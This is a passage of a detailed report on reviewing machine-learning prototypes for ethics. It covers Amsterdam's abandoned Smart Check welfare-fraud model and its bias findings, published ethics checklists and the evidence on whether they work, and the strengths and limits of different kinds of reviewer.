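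The review record should name the exact model version, because "GPT-5 mini" can mean a dated version or the whole family. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with a live product asked which of the two OpenAI was retiring. The team should also keep its own copies of prompts and tests. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompts feature and its Evals testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, and a team that kept its only copies there could have lost part of its review record.

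| Record | What to write down | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, product, dated version and safeguards | Any new version or change of safeguards |
| Prompt | The full text, including the system prompt | Any change to the instructions |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning on or off, answer format | Any change, such as from yes-or-no answers to a ranking |
| Inputs | The messages and records that the model receives | A new language, clinic or type of document |
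| Test set | The pairs, number of repeats, outputs and date | Evidence that it no longer resembles real messages |
| Intervention | What staff do with the answer and the note | Any new use, such as double-booking |

A new review can build on the previous one. After a small change to the prompt, the team can rerun the saved pairs and show reviewers what changed. A new model also needs a fresh look at the supplier's documents.

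The hospital could avoid forced changes by downloading a model whose developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked, although having the weights would not reveal the training data. If it stays with a hosted model, it should run the saved pairs on the replacement before the old version shuts down, because after that it can no longer run both on the same new messages.

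## What happened when Amsterdam tested a welfare model before adopting it?

Amsterdam faced many of the same questions as the invented hospital in the earlier sections, but with a real model. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, predicted which applications for welfare benefits should be investigated. The city tested it on real applications, found it biased, corrected it and tried it on new applicants, then abandoned it in November 2023. The most detailed outside analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and documents from the city.

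### Fewer investigations, better aimed

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint account by reporters from Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

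The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would see fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, since people who receive too much have to pay back the excess.

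Three employees handled each flagged application, according to the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. One checked whether the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. A flag therefore did not lead to an automatic rejection, and the main harm of a wrong flag was an unnecessary investigation.

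### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see how much each one, such as an applicant's assets, raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

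A readable model can still learn from poor data. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had wrongly labelled one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation.

More than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data tends to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose a score of 0.56 was accurate when half the cases were positive, and the true share among ordinary applicants is 7%. The odds then become

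(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%, not 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because caseworkers may flag too many or too few people. But it shows why the city couldn't assume that a threshold suited to the training data would also suit new applications.

### The welfare recipients' objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not approve the plan, which city employees first presented to it in autumn 2021. After the council's feedback, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age.

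These changes did not satisfy the council. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate. De Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

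The fear had a basis, because an algorithm had played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The council's argument about proportionality did not depend on how the model performed, and the city did not yet have its first test results.

### The test without consequences

The city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022, and experts then re-investigated those it flagged. This was Smart Check's proof of concept, since it used real applications but had no consequences for the applicants.

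The results came in May 2022 and were bad. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
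|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, but on the other three measures the non-Dutch applicants fared worse. The table also implies a base rate for each group, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate times the share of people who should not be flagged:

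base rate = 1 − (false positive share ÷ false positive rate)

This gives about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both are much closer to the rate in the training data than to the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports had results from the training data, the consequence-free test and the pilot, but does not state which of these the table shows. The figures are therefore a better guide to the differences between the groups than to how often the model would flag an ordinary applicant.

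The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the city chose false positive share

The city wanted each group to bear an equal burden of unnecessary investigations, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

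This fits *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), the city's guide for developers, which recommends comparing false positives when the intervention is punitive and uses fraud detection as its example. False positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, since the team doesn't need to know how many unflagged applications were free of errors.

Choosing false positive share had a drawback, though. That measure has the smallest gap of the four in the table, at 4 percentage points, while the false positive rate has a gap of 18. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, with the same base rates, an applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 37% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and 28% if Dutch. Someone who cares most about those applicants could reasonably have chosen the false positive rate instead.

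The handbook's decision tree also includes an earlier question about whether the team trusts its labels. Teams that don't should consider counterfactual fairness, which means checking whether a person's result would change if a trait such as ethnicity were different. The question about labels deserved more weight because the city had doubts about its own, and every error measure in the table depends on somebody's judgement that an application was or wasn't worth investigating.

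### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training the model. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the training data has 100 Western people, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western people, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The team gives each investigation-worthy Western person a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and each investigation-worthy non-Western person a weight of 50/60 = 0.83. It reverses the weights for everyone else, giving each Western person 0.83 and each non-Western person 1.25. Each group now counts as 50 worthy and 50 unworthy cases, so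 a feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps to predict the label.

The correction worked by the city's measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

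Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before the reweighting, and that the gap grew afterwards. The city later said it had not included parental status in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected to the whole project because he doubted that judging people by predictions from past data was legitimate, a concern that better weights could not have resolved.

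### The pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on new applicants, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main task. It mostly led to more investigations, and was about as likely as the old process to find applications that needed investigating.

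Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags and would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center account instead describes a human reviewing each application at the same time.

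### The decision to stop

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. A few months later, he said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

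The decision put caseworkers back in charge of the screening, even though the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice, and that many of de Zwart's concerns apply to them too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

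The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the city council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This plan is sensible whether or not the city ever builds another model because random checks, unlike the records of past investigations, can show how often errors occur among people nobody suspected.

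The city's public accounts leave out much of this history. Its register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do. The entry doesn't give the pilot's results. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes the Participation Council's input as "valuable" and mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked it to.

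### Limits of the outside analysis

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the newsroom sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, to the newsroom's knowledge. Lighthouse had to trust the city to supply correct numbers, and saw no sign that it hadn't.

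The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. But the overall findings were much the same.

Lighthouse Reports also gives the 22% difference between women and men without a margin of error. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The gap would be 3.3 percentage points with a margin of about 3.6 either way, so chance could explain it. The real numbers may show a clearer difference, but 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring a gap of this size, and part of the apparent reversal could be noise.

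The newsroom goes too far in arguing that when base rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure always increases the gap on another. If a model wrongly flags anyone, different base rates rule out equality on all four measures in the table, but several gaps can still shrink together.

The table provides a counterexample. The original model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Suppose a revised model flagged 450, with 155 flagged wrongly, and the results for Dutch applicants stayed the same.

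| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 38.5% |

All four gaps are smaller, although none has disappeared. The false discovery gap did increase after Amsterdam's reweighting, but the mathematics did not require this. It also does not require a correction for nationality to make the model less fair to parents.

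### Did the review work?

The consequence-free test caught a serious problem without subjecting anyone to an investigation. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and the city might have used it if it hadn't run the test. The city also measured caseworkers' errors, which taught it something about its existing process that it could have acted on even without a model.

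The test missed the bias against parents because nobody looked for it. It also gave too much confidence in the correction. If the team checked the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, it had no independent evidence that the correction would work on new ones. The last of those applications dated from March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, so the city should have had plenty of newer ones. Experts could have checked a sample of them, again without consequences for anyone, and might well have found the excess flags and the reversal before the pilot.

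Even a larger test would have left some questions open. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that a model's statistical properties are at best vaguely related to what happens to people. In Amsterdam, equal false positive shares would not have shown how distressing the investigations were, or whether the city should have been investigating so many people.

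The review worked in part, since the city found the bias, kept measuring and then stopped the pilot. The pilot limited the harm but still put real applicants at risk of unnecessary investigations. The review came too late for the question of whether to build such a model at all. The Participation Council had raised that question by March 2022, but elected city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, when the city was about to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, one of those members, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

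## What do ethics checklists ask, and do they work?

Amsterdam missed its model's bias against parents because nobody looked for it. Organisations write ethics checklists to prevent this kind of oversight. A checklist is a fixed list of questions or tasks that a team goes through at agreed points in a project. Several organisations publish theirs, and these checklists differ widely in how much evidence a team must produce and in what happens after a bad answer. Researchers have interviewed many people about ethics checklists but have run very few experiments on them.

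### Four published checklists

Deon is a free tool from the data science company DrivenData. A programmer types one command, and a file with 21 questions appears in the project's folder. The questions run from data collection to deployment. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* recommends adding them as the first step of a project.

Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, from Microsoft, covers only fairness but spans six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. Its prototype stage is for go or no-go discussions, which makes it the closest match to a proof-of-concept review. The UK Statistics Authority's *High-level ethics checklist for machine learning* is for people who use machine learning in research and statistics. The University of Rochester Medical Center's 27-item screening checklist, adapted from a World Health Organization framework,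 is for teams that develop or deploy AI in clinics, education or research.

| Checklist | Subject | Stage | Evidence required | What a bad answer triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivenData's Deon | Data science in general | From the start of a project | None, though teams "will want to document" their discussions | Nothing; a team can delete a question or mark it "N/A" |
| Madaio's checklist for Microsoft, prototype stage | Fairness | Go or no-go discussions and code reviews | Documentation of data and model, fairness measurements, user tests, comments from affected groups | Revise the system; if that is impossible, document why and consider aborting development |
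| UK Statistics Authority | Machine learning in research and statistics | Throughout a project | A written record of benefits, any bias found and human oversight | Nothing automatic; teams can ask its data ethics staff for help |
| University of Rochester Medical Center | AI in clinics, education and research | Early screening | A tick for "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", with space for notes | A recommended pause after more than two "No" or "Unclear" answers in a section; an immediate pause after "No" to a starred item |

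The wording of a question largely determines how much a team can learn from answering it. Many of the UK Statistics Authority's questions ask whether the team has "considered" issues such as potential bias. A team that has thought about bias only briefly can truthfully answer "yes". Deon includes the more specific question of whether the team has tested its results for fairness across groups. The hospital with the missed-appointment model could also answer "yes" to that, although its test had only a 28% chance of detecting a 6-point gap between ethnic groups.

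Madaio's prototype stage requires more work. The team documents the limits of its data and model, for example in a datasheet and a model card, and then measures the prototype against fairness criteria. Even if the prototype meets those criteria, the team tests it with different groups of users, because the criteria may not cover every harm. The team also asks affected people, subject experts and colleagues for comments.

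A proof-of-concept team that adopts this stage should make two changes. The checklist assumes that the team set its fairness criteria in an earlier stage, but many projects start at the proof of concept and have none. A team without criteria should write them before it sees any results. The checklist also lists pilots as a possible user test for a prototype, but a pilot affects real people, so it should wait until after the ethics review.

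### When a rule misfires

Only Rochester's checklist has fixed rules for when to stop. They are useful because a junior employee can point to them without first winning an argument. But the rules treat "No" as a warning sign even for the four of the 27 items where it is the reassuring answer.

Three of these items, in the section on well-being and safety, are about whether a tool gives medical advice or treatment, predicts a stigmatised condition, or targets people because they are vulnerable. The hospital's model does none of these things, so the team would answer "No" three times, and the rule, read literally, would recommend a pause. The fourth item, which is starred, is about whether the AI uses sensitive attributes such as race to make predictions. A model that uses no such attributes would trigger an immediate pause, while one that uses them would pass this item.

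Staff at the medical center presumably interpret these items sensibly, but a team elsewhere that copied the form into software could get absurd results. The simplest solution is to print beside each question which answer should raise concern.

The rules can also be too lenient. A "No" to a starred item triggers an immediate pause, but "Unclear" does not. A team could answer "Unclear" to eight of the ten starred items, with no more than two in any section, without triggering either rule. The two items on documenting biases in the training data and measuring performance for different groups are unstarred, so a team that had done neither could still avoid a pause if it answered the rest of that section well.

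### Which groups and harms are on the list?

A checklist can also make people overlook what it leaves out. Rochester's item on group performance lists race, gender, age, language, ability and socioeconomic status. A team in Amsterdam that worked through this list would have missed parents. Madaio warns in the introduction that the most relevant groups often depend on the context and can be hard to identify. Asking a team how it chose its groups is therefore better than giving it a list to tick off.

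DrivenData requires anyone who proposes a new question for Deon to supply a published example of concrete harm that occurred because somebody neglected the issue. The company collects these examples in *Data ethics in the real world*, along with examples of teams that handled a problem well. This requirement keeps the list short and gives teams real cases to discuss, but it also excludes new types of harm until they have hurt somebody.

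### An extended checklist for a proof of concept

The checklist below combines ideas from the four published checklists with tests that a prototype makes possible. Its questions are open-ended, so nobody can answer them with "yes". Each question needs its own evidence, and if the team can't produce it, the reviewers write "unknown" and leave the question unresolved. The completed list is the extended ethics checklist that a project's TRL Card links to.

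| | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will staff do to a person because of the model's output? | A one-sentence description of the intervention, and a list of uses that the team rules out |
| 2 | Why does this need machine learning? | Results of the simplest alternative on the same records, such as a text reminder to everybody |
| 3 | Who could the model harm, and how? | A harm table with a safeguard and a responsible person for each serious harm |
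| 4 | Where did the records come from, and what has anyone done to them since? | A datasheet, with gaps marked as unknown |
| 5 | What did the people in the data agree to? | The exact wording of the consent form, or the reason for using the data without consent |
| 6 | Who is missing from the data? | Numbers in each group, compared with the people on whom staff would use the model |
| 7 | What does the label really measure? | A random sample of labels checked against a second source, with error rates by group |
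| 8 | Which personal details could the team do without? | A reason for keeping each field, and the model's accuracy without the doubtful ones |
| 9 | How do the model's errors differ between groups? | Counts, rates and confidence intervals, and the reasons for choosing these groups and this measure |
| 10 | Which inputs act as proxies? | Results of predicting the protected characteristic from the inputs, and of retraining without suspected proxies |
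| 11 | Which parts come from another organisation? | Exact versions, dated copies of the supplier's documents, and the team's own test results |
| 12 | What do affected people think of the project, including whether it should exist? | Dated notes of their comments, with the team's reply to each objection |
| 13 | How could somebody misuse the model or its data? | Written scenarios, and a list of who has access |
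| 14 | How could staff overrule the model, and how could a person opt out or complain? | A walk-through by someone who would do the job, using invented cases |
| 15 | Who can shut the prototype down and delete its data? | A named person, and a record of a successful trial deletion |

Question 2 expands on the UK Statistics Authority's item about whether machine learning is the most suitable method. Question 12 comes from the first stage of Madaio's checklist, where teams consider whether any group would prefer that the system not exist. Amsterdam's Participation Council held that view, and a list that covered only error rates would have had no place to record it.

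None of the four published checklists has a question on whether a fairness test was large enough to detect a gap between groups, although an earlier stage of Microsoft's checklist suggests collecting extra data on smaller groups. None has a separate question on whether the labels are accurate. As a result, a team can answer every other fairness question well and still rely on a test that could not have found a problem.

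### A weak answer and an adequate one

Suppose the hospital's team gives this answer to question 9:

> We checked for bias. The model does not use ethnicity, and we found no significant difference between groups.

Both claims in the second sentence are true, but the answer is weak. A model can use ethnicity through proxies, and "no significant difference" could mean that the groups are alike or that the test was too small. Reviewers cannot tell which, because the team gives no numbers.

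An adequate answer would look more like this:

> Before the test, we chose to compare false positive rates, because staff might double-book flagged patients. The model wrongly flagged 81 of 810 attending patients in group A (10%) and 12 of 75 in group B (16%). The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 14.5, so we cannot rule out a serious difference. We would need about 310 attending patients from group B for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. We have not tested parents or people with disabilities separately. Until we have more data, we are asking for approval only for reminder calls.

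The second answer is less reassuring than the first but much more useful, because a reviewer can check the arithmetic, object to the choice of measure, or ask why the team left out parents. It also connects the evidence to a specific request, so reviewers know what they would be approving.

### What users want from a checklist

Microsoft's checklist came out of a study of its intended users. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They drafted a checklist while conducting 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness in their jobs. They then held 27 workshops with 38 people, who used notes to mark items they wanted to change and coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult. The researchers revised the draft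 after each of two rounds.

Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study said that fairness work happened by chance and depended on individuals who cared about it. Those people often worried that raising problems would hurt their careers. Many participants thought a formal process would help if it fitted their existing work. Madaio and colleagues therefore organized their checklist by project stage instead of by ethical principle, and linked each stage to points where teams already review their work.

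Some items remained hard to carry out. Most participants thought they would struggle to get comments from a wide range of affected people, because they lacked the resources or a suitable method. Teams that already monitored their products after launch typically tracked measures such as revenue and speed, not fairness.

This study provides good evidence of what practitioners want and what gets in their way, but no evidence that the checklist works, because the researchers did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. They also recruited through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness.

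### An experiment with datasheets

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran an experiment to see whether documentation helps people notice ethical problems. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them an invented task. A chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and identify suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs as sample training data, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.

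Boyd randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the data was heavily male and white, and the people pictured had not necessarily consented. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them with increasingly direct questions, and only the last mentioned ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
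|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet group did better without prompting (64% against 33%), but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.22, so a difference at least this unlikely would occur in roughly one experiment in five even if datasheets had no effect. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

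One engineer read the datasheet in order and joked that much of it didn't matter for the task. The engineer then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the data's impact on the people in it, saw that the answer was no, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Supporters hope a good question will have this effect.

Another engineer found it reassuring that the datasheet existed, thinking somebody had probably already discussed the concerns. This engineer still read it critically, but a busier reader might not have. The only participant who never opened the datasheet was also the only one who named no ethical issue.

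Boyd's interviews also offer some support for checklists. Eight participants had not mentioned any ethical or legal issues before she asked about them directly, and seven of the eight then named one. A single question can apparently bring out concerns that people would otherwise keep to themselves or not think of. But this part of the study had no comparison group, and people may look harder for an ethical problem when a researcher has just asked about one.

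Another reason for caution is that the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news. The participants also read a completed datasheet about somebody else's data, whereas a team that fills in a form about its own project has more reason to present it favourably.

### What 161 studies of industry add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, dated from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Of the 161, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, but only two ran controlled experiments. Even if both had tested checklists, that would be very little evidence about a practice that many companies have adopted.

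The review does show that companies use such tools more than they did, but the evidence doesn't show that their products are fairer. In early studies, many participants had never heard of the fairness tools that researchers showed them. A 2024 follow-up on fairness checklists found that data scientists and product managers were adapting the questions and building them into their normal work. Deng and colleagues also describe teams whose employers now consider good documentation when measuring their performance.

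The problems that practitioners report have changed less. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 describe guidance and tools that are too general for a specific stage or use. Most of the research comes from the United States and Europe, and most of it relies on practitioners' self-reports. Two of the reviewers helped design Microsoft's checklist, although they don't present the review as evidence that the checklist works.

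A proper trial of a checklist would plant known flaws in a prototype's data and test results, then give the same prototype to several dozen teams. Researchers would randomly assign half the teams to use a checklist that requires evidence. They could record how many flaws each team found, how many false alarms it raised, and whether it changed its recommendation. To find out whether checklists prevent harm, they would also have to follow real projects after launch.

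### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that a checklist gives people an easy way to look responsible, because a team under pressure can answer "yes" to everything and carry on. Several practitioners in the study by Madaio and colleagues shared this worry. One recalled colleagues who wrongly believed their software was secure once they had completed a security checklist. Another pointed out that product managers have an incentive to look as if they have done the right thing.

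This has happened in aviation, even with much simpler questions. Madaio and colleagues describe how misuse of checklists contributed to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots missed critical steps because they skipped items they thought were redundant or ran several together. They did this even though their own lives were at risk, so a software team can do it with a question about consent.

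Deng and colleagues found similar complaints across their review. Practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into "check-the-box" exercises, and documentation often became a compliance task. In one study they cite, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair.

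Critics also object that checklists turn moral questions into technical ones. A team can reduce an error rate, so it concentrates on that and neglects to ask whether it should build the system. Amsterdam removed some variables after hearing from the Participation Council, but that did not settle whether the city should run an algorithm on every applicant.

Boyd's participants also tended to look for technical solutions. Many expressed concern about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. Most instead discussed how to change the mix of people in the photographs, partly because one of the interview questions prompted this. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, and one of them planned to automate the editing. They had noticed a real problem, but an edited photograph of a white man gives little information about how the model will perform on Black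 women.

### What supporters answer

Supporters agree that a checklist cannot guarantee fairness. Madaio and colleagues want it to start discussions that would not otherwise take place. They compare this with structural engineering, where checklists help ensure that the right people have met and talked about the risks. DrivenData similarly describes its questions as prompts for people who already take ethics seriously. This is a reasonable aim, but a checklist used this way offers little protection against a team that doesn't want the discussion. The comparison with engineering isn't strong evidence, because there has been little research on whether those checklists work.

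The more persuasive argument is that a checklist gives employees standing to object. One participant in the Microsoft study complained that the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to speak up, so raising a concern meant being "the annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted a "big red button" that anybody could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. If a form requires an answer about consent, an employee who points out that the answer is missing is only doing their job.

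Other fields provide some support for this. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen to them. One of the practitioners described a similar change with software for people with disabilities. Teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later held them back. That is one person's account, and other changes in the company may have contributed.

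The right to object is less useful if no one has to act on the objection. Microsoft's checklist only has teams "consider" aborting development, so a manager can consider it and carry on. A fixed rule like Rochester's is harder to ignore, but it gives teams a reason to avoid the answers that trigger it. Some participants in the Microsoft study feared that numerical targets would be easy to game, and Madaio and colleagues left them out of the checklist.

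It seems better for missing evidence to trigger the rule. The hospital's team could not start double-booking until it had answered question 9 with numbers, whatever they were. The team would gain nothing by writing "yes", and the reviewers would still have to judge whether a 6-point gap was acceptable. The team could still invent or select its evidence, so someone outside the team needs access to the test results.

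Boyd suggests asking about ethics at irregular intervals, because people who get the same question at every meeting may start to answer "no" out of habit. An organisation can check for this by reviewing its completed checklists. If the answers hardly vary between projects and have never led a team to change anything, people are probably answering without much thought.

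## Who should carry out the review?

If the hospital's team judges its own answers to the checklist, it can approve a test that was too small or a consent form it never read. An outside reviewer is more likely to object, but usually knows less about the project and often can only give advice.

| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Knows the data and code best, but perhaps not the people affected | None | Can change the prototype at once |
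| Internal panel | Knows the organisation and can see confidential material | Limited, because it shares an employer with the team | Can block a project if management agrees to that |
| Research ethics committee | Knows about consent and privacy, often less about machine learning | Separate from the team, usually within the same institution | Can refuse approval, but only for research within its remit |
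| Funder | Can compare many proposals, but usually sees plans instead of prototypes | Separate from the team, though it wants its projects to succeed | Can withhold money |
| Independent committee | Depends on its members and on what the organisation shows them | Greatest, if the organisation doesn't control appointments | Usually advice only |

None of the five does well in every column, so combining them makes sense. The hospital's team could assemble the evidence, an internal panel with the power to block the project could check it, and an outside committee could publish its own opinion.

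### What research ethics committees miss

Research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, exist to protect people who take part in research. Many prototypes fall outside their rules, although many teams assume that a committee will deal with the ethics of a prototype.

The main American regulation, the Common Rule, generally treats people as research subjects only if researchers interact with them or use private information that identifies them. A team that downloads public photographs or receives hospital records without names may therefore not need approval. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge, so a hospital can classify a model for its own clinics as service improvement. The rule generally does not cover companies that take no federal money.

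A project that does reach a board may still not get the review it needs, because under the Common Rule boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. A board could check how the hospital stores its patients' records without asking whether double-booking would make one ethnic group wait longer.

As a result, careful teams can face more scrutiny than careless ones. Sony AI went to a review board before it paid people for their photographs, but a team that scraped the same number of faces from the web might not have needed anyone's approval.

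### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover harms to society that review boards leave out (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and society review*). Researchers who win a grant from a participating programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and say how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them and can ask for changes. The researchers receive no money until they complete the process.

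Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the review worked with a large AI grant programme. The issues the panel raised most often were harms to minority groups, involving a wider range of people in the research, misuse, and who was represented in the data. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% is 37% to 77%, which is what 15 people out of 26 would give.

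These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported by a small group, and the people who ran the review also evaluated it. Researchers may be reluctant to criticise a panel that will handle their next grant. The evaluation did not test whether the projects caused less harm.

The first review takes place before there is a prototype, so a funder that pays in instalments could hold a second review at the proof-of-concept stage and release the rest of the money afterwards.

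### An independent committee that can only advise

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The committee mainly reviews projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. It publishes most of its papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow individual projects in unusual detail.

Under the *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference*, the committee can give six kinds of advice:

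- A: approve the project.
- B: approve it with minor amendments.
- C: approve it with major amendments.
- D: reject it.
- E: provide more information so that the committee can advise.
- F: continue or change course, for a policy that is already in operation.

The advice goes to the chief constable, who runs the force, and in some cases to the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees it. Neither has to follow it, but if they don't, they must tell the committee and would ordinarily give reasons.

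The committee's independence is also limited. The commissioner appoints the chair and most of the members, usually with the chief constable's agreement. Together they can remove a member if they reasonably consider it in the public interest, though they must justify this in writing. The force and the commissioner's office each have a representative on the committee. However, members are unpaid, the lab's staff leave before the private discussion, and any member can have a dissent recorded in the minutes.

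### The meeting of 1 July 2020

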